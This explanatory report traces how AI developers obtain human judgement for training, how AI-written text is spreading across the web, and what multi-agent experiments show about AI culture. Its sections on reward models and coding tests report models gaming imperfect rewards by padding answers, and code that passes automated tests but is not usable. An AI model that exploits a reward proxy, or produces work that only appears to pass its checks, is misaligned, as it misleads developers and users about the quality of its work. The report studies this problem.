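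About 40 contractors rated answers for InstructGPT. A reward model trained on their ratings correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of raters it had not learned from, while raters agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. That was enough for people to prefer the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

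### Why old ratings wear out

A reward model only approximates its raters' judgments. If it slightly overrates long answers, the language model still improves at first, because better answers do score higher. Once it has made the easy improvements, padding becomes the easiest way to raise the score. OpenAI researchers saw a decline of this kind in 2020, when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. With moderate training, people liked the summaries more. With much more training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less than the ones the language model wrote at the start.

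Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Thousands of human ratings would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated many answers to each request and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. The large model's score for the chosen answers followed roughly

d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b is the growing cost of the smaller model's errors. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the score to 0.75.

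Developers can limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, but this also limits how much it can improve. They can also collect new ratings from people. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using the latest version's answers, because a reward model that had not been trained on such answers quickly became less accurate. Developers would need these ratings even if human tastes never changed, since the model's answers change during training. Once training is finished, the model can keep behaving as it does without new ratings.

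### What developers buy now

According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), developers began to worry in about 2025 that models trained on ratings of chatbot replies sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to use. Programming was an exception because code can be tested automatically, but no such tests exist for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

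One of these workers, who uses the name Katya, had lost much of her marketing work to AI. She joined a project at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce training data. Several hundred people were writing sample user requests, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later told the workers it had been cancelled.

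Such a list, often called a rubric, can serve as a reward. A rubric for a company valuation might give three points for the correct debt figure, two for comparing similar firms, and minus two for an unsupported forecast. Rubrics from the data company Snorkel AI can run to several pages (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). When two reviewers score the same answer differently, the company treats the rubric as inconsistent and revises it.

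Developers also buy practice environments, simulated workplaces where an AI agent can open files and use software. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) ("A campus recruitment platform adds a $1 billion AI training business in a year") describes a petroleum engineer who must combine well data, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. Unlike programmers, petroleum engineers have not left a vast public record of their work. Handshake, a recruitment company for students, finds people who have done such jobs and rebuilds their working environment, with tasks and ways to check the AI's work.

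Developers also buy records of real work. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of AI model data") reports that in China, one record of real user behaviour can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a complex job across several software tools can cost about 10,000 yuan. 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* ("A conversation with Maxinsights") describes how the company Maxinsights collects data for robots by paying people to wear cameras while they cook, clean and fold clothes.

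### The size of the market

Advertised pay for training AI models reaches $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for some physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, so most probably work part-time or for far less than the lawyers.

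Mercor's revenue figures are the most detailed. They come from a financial document summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly made 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year") (茄子, 2026). The table compares them with figures for three other firms.

| Firm | Revenue | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
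|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Financial document | 茄子 |
| Handshake's AI business | About $1 billion, from nothing in little more than a year | Chief executive | 虎嗅网 |
| Snorkel AI | $375 million a year, at the rate of September 2026 | Chief executive | Deutscher |
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion in 2024 | *Forbes* | Z Finance |

Much of this money goes to workers. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, and Handshake pays its experts 60% to 70%. Mercor's claim of $4 million a day is plausible, since that is almost $1.5 billion a year and the company's revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year.

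Human data has few buyers. Developers of general-purpose models supplied 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the market could shrink quickly if two or three companies changed their methods. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that each leading AI company spends about $1 billion a year on human data, as reported in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* ("AI gold rush! Demand for training data explodes as Snorkel AI's valuation soars to $3.5 billion") (張, 2026).

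Paying a lot for data does not guarantee expert judgement. Z Finance describes a Chinese order for 100,000 answers on law, medicine and programming at 50 yuan each. After several layers of subcontractors took a cut, the students who did the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan per answer. The buyer checked only 3% to 5% of such data, so contractors prepared the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest.

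Investors are nevertheless betting that the market for human data will grow. The data company Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that demand for specialist knowledge grows as models become more capable (2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Scale, another data company, accepts Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience but expects human data to move into interactive environments instead of disappearing. Both companies sell what they predict AI developers will need.

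### AI models as raters

A language model is the cheapest substitute for a human rater. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. It then chooses the less harmful answer from each of a set of pairs, and these choices train the reward model. People wrote the principles and rated answers for helpfulness, but not for harmfulness.

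In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model with AI feedback and another with human feedback. People then compared each model's summaries with those of a model that had received neither kind of feedback. They preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries 71% of the time and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time, a difference too small to rule out chance.

AI raters can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. In a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 85% of the time when choosing between chatbot answers, excluding ties, while two people agreed 81% of the time. An AI rater can do this without superhuman judgement if it always picks the answer most people prefer. If each person independently picks that answer 90% of the time, two people agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), while the AI rater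 agrees with each of them on 90%.

The same study found serious faults. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Other models gave better ratings to answers padded with repetition. When grading maths, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 cases by default but only 3 when it had a reference answer. Current models are much better at maths, but the result helps explain why developers buy reference answers. In November 2026, Mercor was still recruiting people without a specialism to write them, according to an email quoted in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026).

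Professional work has been harder to grade. In 2025, OpenAI tested an automatic grader on GDPval, a collection of work tasks from 44 occupations. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Models grade better with a detailed rubric. For HealthBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers to health questions. On the criteria that OpenAI checked, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

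Doctors supplied the standards for HealthBench and a model applied them, so a small amount of expert time can support a large amount of grading. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The AI model race enters its second half"), describes a similar arrangement at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Experts wrote eight rules for finding patients with one type of cancer in medical records, then refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The system was right 93% of the time.

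### Automatic tests need authors

Automatic tests can replace human raters in much coding and maths training, but a test checks only what its author thought to include. In 2025, the evaluation group METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use. Common problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality.

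Newer models write much better code, yet 張 reports that programming is still among the fields with the strongest demand for Snorkel's data. Demand should have fallen there first if automatic tests removed the need for people. People still have to invent tasks that the latest model can't do and specify what the tests should cover, including security and speed. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects all the data that leading developers use to involve people for the foreseeable future, but says it will all need automation too.

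### Skill or preference?

AI developers may still need people because people know how to do things that models can't. They may also need them because people are the only source of evidence about their own wishes. These two kinds of knowledge differ in what could prove a rater wrong. A load test can show that an engineer is wrong about a beam, but no physical test can show that a patient should value a longer life above comfort. Some tasks may require both kinds of judgement. A lawyer grading a settlement letter needs skill to check whether the cited cases apply, but whether the terms are good also depends on how much the client wants the dispute to end.

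The prices suggest that developers are mostly buying skill. If they mainly wanted to know what users like, they could pay ordinary users far less than $400 an hour. But AI can overtake people's skill. According to 虎嗅网, Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, argues that each new generation of models needs harder tasks. In principle, though, every ability Handshake teaches a model reduces future demand for its services. The company is also developing an automatic grader.

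Fast-growing revenue does not show whether this need will last. Sales would rise if models always required fresh expertise, but they would also rise if developers were buying a record of each occupation once and had many occupations left. Many do remain. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 923 occupations and finds that only 208 have even one task covered by at least five questions in its collection of public AI tests. (Mercor sells such tests, and it counted only those that models have not already mastered.) A company can reuse a good rubric for a job until the law, tools or standards of that job change.

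Preferences are probably a smaller part of the market but harder to replace. Paid raters are an imperfect source because they follow the developer's instructions and may not resemble the model's users. Pooling their choices also hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A reward model that fits these choices scores short answers ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than long ones, and a language model trained to maximise that score will write short answers for everyone. To suit both groups, it needs information about the person it is answering.

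Users show companies much of what they want, without being paid, when they rate a reply, rewrite it or ask for something different. These signals can mislead, since people often reward a model for agreeing with them. But even if companies used them to stop buying ratings altogether, their models would still depend on living people to reveal what they want.

Developers can use a model to predict many of a person's preferences without asking about each one. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model given the transcripts correctly predicted about 69% of their answers to a long-running social survey. The participants themselves repeated only 81% of their answers two weeks later, so the model was about 85% as accurate as their own earlier answers. Predictions based only on facts such as age, sex and race were clearly less accurate.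 The interviews greatly reduced the number of questions people had to answer, but the predictions still depended on those people first talking about their lives.

Predictions of what people want also go out of date. In 1996, 27% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriage, and in 2023 the figure was 71%. A model with only the earlier record might have predicted some change from the views of younger people, but it would have needed new evidence from the public to confirm how far or how fast opinion had moved. For a new product or kind of relationship, there may be no earlier opinions to use, and people may not know what they want until they have tried it.

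## Is AI shrinking the human sources it learns from?

AI companies pay specialists for ratings and worked examples, but most of what their models learned came from people writing for one another. For example, a programmer answers a stranger's question, someone else corrects the answer, and both posts later become training text. If people now take such questions to a chatbot in private, they leave no public answer for the next model to learn from.

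### The questions that left Stack Overflow

The steepest decline is at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The table shows the number of new questions in selected months, using figures from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* ("Stack Overflow below 1,000 questions a month", 2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
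| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These counts exclude deleted questions and vary with the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314 for December 2025, and its July figure of 1,442 is higher than KIberblick's 1,175. Later deletions could explain the July difference but not the December one. Both differences are much smaller than the overall fall.

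Stack Overflow had lost almost half its monthly questions before ChatGPT appeared. Many programmers blame a harsh tone towards beginners and moderators who closed questions quickly. To separate AI's effect from such causes, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, chosen because OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

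In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000. Some of that might have happened anyway, so researchers compared the fall with changes in posting on other sites. They estimated that Stack Overflow's posts had fallen by 25% relative to those sites by the end of the six months. For example, if posts on the other sites had fallen by 11%, Stack Overflow would have had 0.67/0.89, or about 75%, of the posts otherwise expected.

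This method can't rule out a new problem that affected only Stack Overflow. But the site's older problems are unlikely to explain most of the change, because the number of weekly posts was falling by about 7,000 a year before ChatGPT and then fell by 20,000 in half a year.

Basic questions have declined the most. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mainly about the programming language Python. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the total shrank so much that advanced questions would also have fallen, from about 16,000 a month to little more than 2,000, if the same percentages held across the whole site.

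It is less clear whether experts are leaving faster than beginners. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines at every level of experience in the first six months. A later University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors over 17 months found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

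Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In its 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking harder questions and using the site to check AI's answers, according to a company statement in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The archive remains useful for checking those answers, though over time more of it will describe older tools.

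### Where people still ask people

Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion communities, shows no such decline. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities where people seek factual help, such as legal advice or technical support, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting. The comparison covered the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the factual communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was a 3.4% fall.

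They also repeated the calculation at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect. This check matters because communities can grow or shrink at different rates for years without AI. For instance, communities where people ask questions out of curiosity seemed to lose 18% of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been losing about 18% a year.

Machine-written posts could in principle have hidden a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the AI-written share rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the factual communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding even the 8.3% decline reported by an earlier Reddit study would have required a difference of about 5 points. Their evidence on replies is weaker, because the detectors barely distinguished some models' comments from people's.

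AI may reduce public discussion most where answers are easy to check. A programmer can often test a chatbot's answer in seconds by running the code, but someone in a dispute with a landlord may want to hear from people who have been through one. Reddit's stability therefore doesn't cast much doubt on Stack Overflow's collapse.

PPC Land reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year while total visits rose, because visits by crawlers (programs that copy web pages) grew by more than human visits fell. Comparing two years can't show how much of the fall was due to AI. The figures also don't measure editing, but Wikipedia recruits its volunteer editors from its readers, so fewer readers could mean fewer editors.

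### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl had collected since 2019. The AI share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and since then has risen by 8.1 points a year.

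A detector's raw count can be too high or too low. Suppose it flags a share f of all pages, wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, and catches a share s of the AI ones. The true AI share, p, is then

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text online. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. On test collections, it detected about 72% of AI-written text in English but only 36% in other languages. Their full model adds a second detector for English and lets error rates vary by type of page.

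The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector and found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, compared with Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English-only pages in August. Detector errors probably explain little of this gap. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, roughly Pew's rate, and catches 72% of AI pages, the formula raises 10% to about 13%. For the corrected figure to reach 33%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the two teams chose their thresholds differently and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

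As a check, the Pew Research Center ran some of the pages through a commercial detector from the same developer, and the two detectors agreed 96% of the time. But chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, because most pages showed no signs of AI.

AI's share of new pages is higher. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date. The marketing firm Graphite found that AI's share of newly published articles had stayed at about 50% since January 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026).

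| Pages counted | AI share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| All languages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English only, August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| New articles since January 2025 | About 50% | Graphite |

None of these figures shows that people are writing less. If people had published 100 pages and AI then added 32, the AI share would be 24% even though no human pages were lost. The immediate problem for developers is finding the human pages among the AI ones. Links between sites can help somewhat, because Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to most. It appears on 12% of pages in that group, compared with 28% in the least connected group, and on only about 6%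 of pages on US government and university domains.

### Are people starting to write like machines?

Some features of AI's style are spreading. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as common in 2026 as in 2023, and the comma before "and" in a list was 63% more common. But those pages include AI writing, so the counts don't show whether people have changed how they write.

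The evidence from scientific abstracts is more mixed. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) analysed abstracts from a database of more than 2.7 million research papers. The use of words and punctuation typical of AI rose sharply from early 2023. The combined vocabulary grew faster than before, although it might have shrunk if everyone were converging on one style. The most common words also changed more from year to year. Convergence is still possible, since scientists could be writing about a wider range of subjects in increasingly similar sentences.

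As styles converge, AI detectors will probably make more mistakes. They already had trouble with people who write in plain, predictable English. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an earlier test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The rate fell to 11.6% after the researchers used AI to revise the essays.

### Two communities in autumn 2026

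Decompilation means reconstructing a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs. Volunteers used to spend years decompiling a single video game. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because software can automatically check whether the rebuilt program matches the original. By that month, hobbyists were using AI to do much of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, October 2026) reports that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

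More games may well get new source code despite the closure, but beginners lose a reason to learn from the hobby's experienced volunteers and eventually to teach others. AI can do this task without those volunteers because its output can be checked against the original game. They would be harder to replace if they were also inventing methods for problems that no program can check.

Mathematicians are still publishing, but by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). A disclosure can cover anything from tidying sentences to finding the proof, so the figure does not measure how much of the mathematics came from AI.

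In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming the field by treating famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it. Understanding also affects what mathematicians pass on, because someone who understands a proof can explain why it works and see which question to ask next. The proof-checking software Lean can check a proof without anyone doing either. If mathematicians stopped explaining proofs and finding new questions, people would be less able to judge which new theorems mattered.

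### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar set out a formal version of this worry in 2026. Their model concerns human knowledge, unlike the technical collapse of models trained on their own output. It makes three main assumptions:

1. Good decisions need both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation.
2. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to the shared knowledge. They get no reward for that addition.
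3. AI gives good advice about a person's situation but adds nothing to the shared knowledge.

For example, a farmer who investigates a failed crop saves next year's harvest and may also tell the neighbours about a new pest. A farmer who gets the diagnosis from AI can save the harvest without telling anyone. If many farmers do this, their shared knowledge goes out of date. Investigating becomes less rewarding, because people need that knowledge to make sense of what they find. So they investigate less, and the shared knowledge declines further.

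The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward. A much simpler model than the original shows why. Let K be the level of shared knowledge, with 1 as the level before AI, and let a be the share of the reward for effort that AI removes. Suppose effort is (K(1 − a))^η, where η (eta) is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1%. If knowledge holds steady when effort equals K, and η is below 1, it settles at

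K = (1 − a)^(η/(1 − η))

If AI removes half the reward and η is 0.5, shared knowledge falls by half. If η is 0.8, only about 6% of it remains. If η is 1 or more, each loss of knowledge reduces effort by at least as much, and knowledge falls towards zero.

In the full model, more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though each piece of advice is better. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) accepts that people's unrewarded contributions create a real problem, but criticises the model for assuming that AI can't produce general knowledge. The mathematical proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 count against that assumption, at least where a checker can verify the results. The paper also points out that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI. The contrast between Stack Overflow and Reddit suggests that the response differs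 greatly between kinds of knowledge, so one part of the shared stock could shrink while another doesn't.

Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis suggests limiting the accuracy of AI advice. The critique calls such a limit politically unrealistic and instead recommends better ways of collecting and checking human knowledge.

### When models and users persuade each other

Even if people keep writing, they may increasingly repeat what AI has told them. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this can leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In their mathematical model, this can arise when AI learns from people who have learned from AI, and people and AI put too much trust in each other's beliefs.

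Suppose everyone has seen the same weak evidence for a claim and puts the odds at 2 to 1, or 67%. A language model trained on their writing also gives odds of 2 to 1. If people mistake its answer for independent evidence, they multiply its odds by their own and arrive at 4 to 1, or 80%. The next model learns from them and answers 4 to 1, and people who repeat the mistake arrive at 16 to 1, or 94%. They have become more confident without any new evidence, and the claim may still be false.

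Qiu and colleagues also looked for early signs of this in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They found that the range of concepts in the conversations narrowed around the release of some new model versions, and they call this partial support for the hypothesis. But a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that users share a false belief, and users may have started using the new versions for different tasks.

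People can break the loop by checking a claim against the world or against sources that don't depend on the model. So it matters who still does original reporting and observation, and how many pages they publish.

### Blocks, licences and payment per visit

Many of the people and companies that publish original work now want to control how AI uses it. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it, so some owners block them on the server. According to Lorica, owners can increasingly set different rules for search, training and AI agents. One academic publisher lets AI research products retrieve passages from selected books but does not let anyone train a model on them.

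The internet company Cloudflare is testing a way for websites to charge crawlers for each visit. When a crawler requests a page, the website can reply with a price and the code 402, which means "payment required". The crawler's operator can then pay for the page or do without it.

Blocking AI crawlers protects only future work, because developers keep the archives they have already copied. Courts may award damages for past copying, but damages don't remove what a model has already learned. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, so the payment was for how Anthropic had obtained the books, not for training on them.

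Writers have the most bargaining power over material that is new and hard to get elsewhere. The only newspaper that sends a reporter to council meetings can charge more for its work than any of fifty outlets covering the same election. But its bargaining power is limited because copyright protects the reporter's wording, not the facts. Owning a large, active platform also helps. PPC Land puts Reddit's income from data licences at $36 million in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow is in a weaker position because its contributors' licences let others reuse their posts and few new posts are arriving.

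AI companies also have a source that writers can't withhold. When a programmer asks a chatbot a question, the company may keep the question, the answer and the follow-up message reporting whether the code worked. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, this knowledge now belongs to the AI company instead of the public, which gives the most popular chatbots an advantage over their competitors. AI companies as a group may therefore lose a free public source of human writing while the largest ones gain a private one.

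### More work, less of it in public

AI can also help people produce more for others to learn from. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did short writing tasks such as press releases. Those who had ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and graders scored their work 18% higher. AI can also send readers to human writing. One study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found that Google's AI summaries raised the number of comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that appear in its search results.

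AI can improve individual works while reducing the variety among them. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

Programmers may also discuss their work less in public as they produce more. *Coding Alone?*, a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, found a weaker link between how much individual programmers produced and how much they took part in public reviews and comments. Exchanges between projects and with new people also declined, but less than other kinds. A model can still learn from finished code that is public, but it learns less about failed approaches if programmers no longer discuss them publicly.

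## Can AI systems build a culture of their own?

If people published less, AI systems might still learn from one another, since AI agents can already read each other's notes and run each other's code. This exchange would count as cumulative culture only if agents inherited results from earlier agents, improved on them, and after many rounds reached something that no single agent could have reached with the same effort. Spreading and changing information is not enough, since people do that with rumours too.

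### How one model's work reaches another

Copying weights is the most faithful way for AI systems to pass on an ability, though it doesn't improve the ability. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. A person, by comparison, needs years to learn a trade.

AI systems can pass new results to each other through notes and code. Any capable model can read these with little computing, but a note leaves out whatever its writer did not notice or thought too obvious to mention. Code is more reliable because the next agent can run it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, turns such text into a lasting ability but takes far more computing than reading a note.

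Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal over many generations. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability q, the first failure comes on average at learner number

1 / (1 − q)

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how suddenly AI might improve, uses this relationship to explain why better copying could make culture much more useful. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles the average length of the chain from 10 learners to 20, and raising it to 99.9% increases the average to 1,000.

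### Selection or drift?

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether agents could develop habits of cooperation over ten generations. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, a donor could give away some of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. Everyone gained if everyone gave, but each agent did better in the short run by giving nothing. Donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been, and how generous the recipient's partner had been before that.

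After each game, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative in three of five runs. The first generation in those runs had given away at least 50% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs, and in several Gemini 1.5 Flash groups it rose and then collapsed.

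Claude's strategies also grew longer, but not every addition was useful. One tenth-generation strategy had a special rule for the final rounds, although no agent knew when the game would end. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so Claude may simply drift towards generosity whenever it rewrites a strategy, a possibility Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out.

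*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a control for such drift. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their written instructions, solved arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with one that had a rewritten version of a successful agent's instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds.

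In the control, the software removed agents at random, and accuracy still went from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.117). If the rise was real, rewriting alone could account for about half of the improvement in the market. The market selected for accuracy, since its agents ended up significantly more accurate than the control's. But agents that wrote out more of their working were more accurate, so the instructions had probably come to include advice that an experienced user could have given at the start.

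### Long chains with few new ideas

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world where agents look for food, reproduce, and die after at most 100 steps. They can leave texts on the ground for others to read and revise. Each run started with 20 agents and lasted up to 3,000 steps.

The texts formed long lines of descent. Under standard conditions, the longest line in each run averaged 175 generations of texts. In one case, greetings and offers to cooperate led to a protocol for sharing energy and then to a detailed master plan. However, most texts received a novelty score of zero, and only about 0.4% were moderately or highly novel. (Claude models assigned these scores and worked out which texts had influenced which.)

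Populations of agents that couldn't read one another's texts lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 for those that could. The researchers suggest that they lasted longer because they had less information to process. The inherited texts did not help the population survive. Agents elaborated on the texts over many generations, but the experiment offers little evidence that later texts worked better than earlier ones.

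### Teaching a newcomer an invented language

In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied how agents pass on a language. Only one agent could see a sick alien, and only its partner had the treatment manual. Each character they sent used up a second. They wrote in English when they had 2,000 seconds, but leading models invented codes when they had only 150 and could talk freely between rounds. In one GPT-5.4 run, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

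The researchers then replaced the first agent with a newcomer that could study up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and they asked their partners what unfamiliar terms meant. After the change, success with one GPT-5.4 code rose from 85% of rounds to 97%, while success with a code from Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 94% to 55%. Meta's Llama 3.3, which did not invent a code of its own, could partly learn one from Claude.

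Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. Their experiment gives evidence for one of these, inheritance, but it included only one change of agent, so it could not show improvements building up over generations.

### A group that checks its own work

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, provides the clearest case of accumulation. A group of small models, with between 1 billion and 4 billion weights each, repeated four steps:

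1. The software generates maths problems close to the limit of what the group can solve.
2. Each model writes solutions, and all the others check them. A single objection is enough to reject a solution.
3. The models rank the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
4. Once 1,024 checked solutions have accumulated, the models train on them.

Performance rose steadily over the rounds. Average scores on four tests of maths and science increased by 8.8 to 18.9 points, depending on the model. Each model also scored 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than it did with the best of six other training methods. Groups of different-sized models improved faster than groups of similar ones.

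Without the checking step, the final average was 37.8 instead of 54.8. The models had started at about 41.5, so training on unchecked solutions made them worse. The models did better as a group than they did when trained individually, but much larger models could already solve such problems. The experiment therefore shows that the ratchet works, but not that it can produce knowledge new to the world.

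### What gets lost in a summary

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared a chain of agents with one agent working alone. The agents played in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, such as that two dials must match the settings shown by a set of lamps. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each, each leaving a note of up to 300 characters for the next.

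All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For most of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four lives. The chain was still improving at the end, so it accumulated knowledge, but more slowly than one agent with a good memory.

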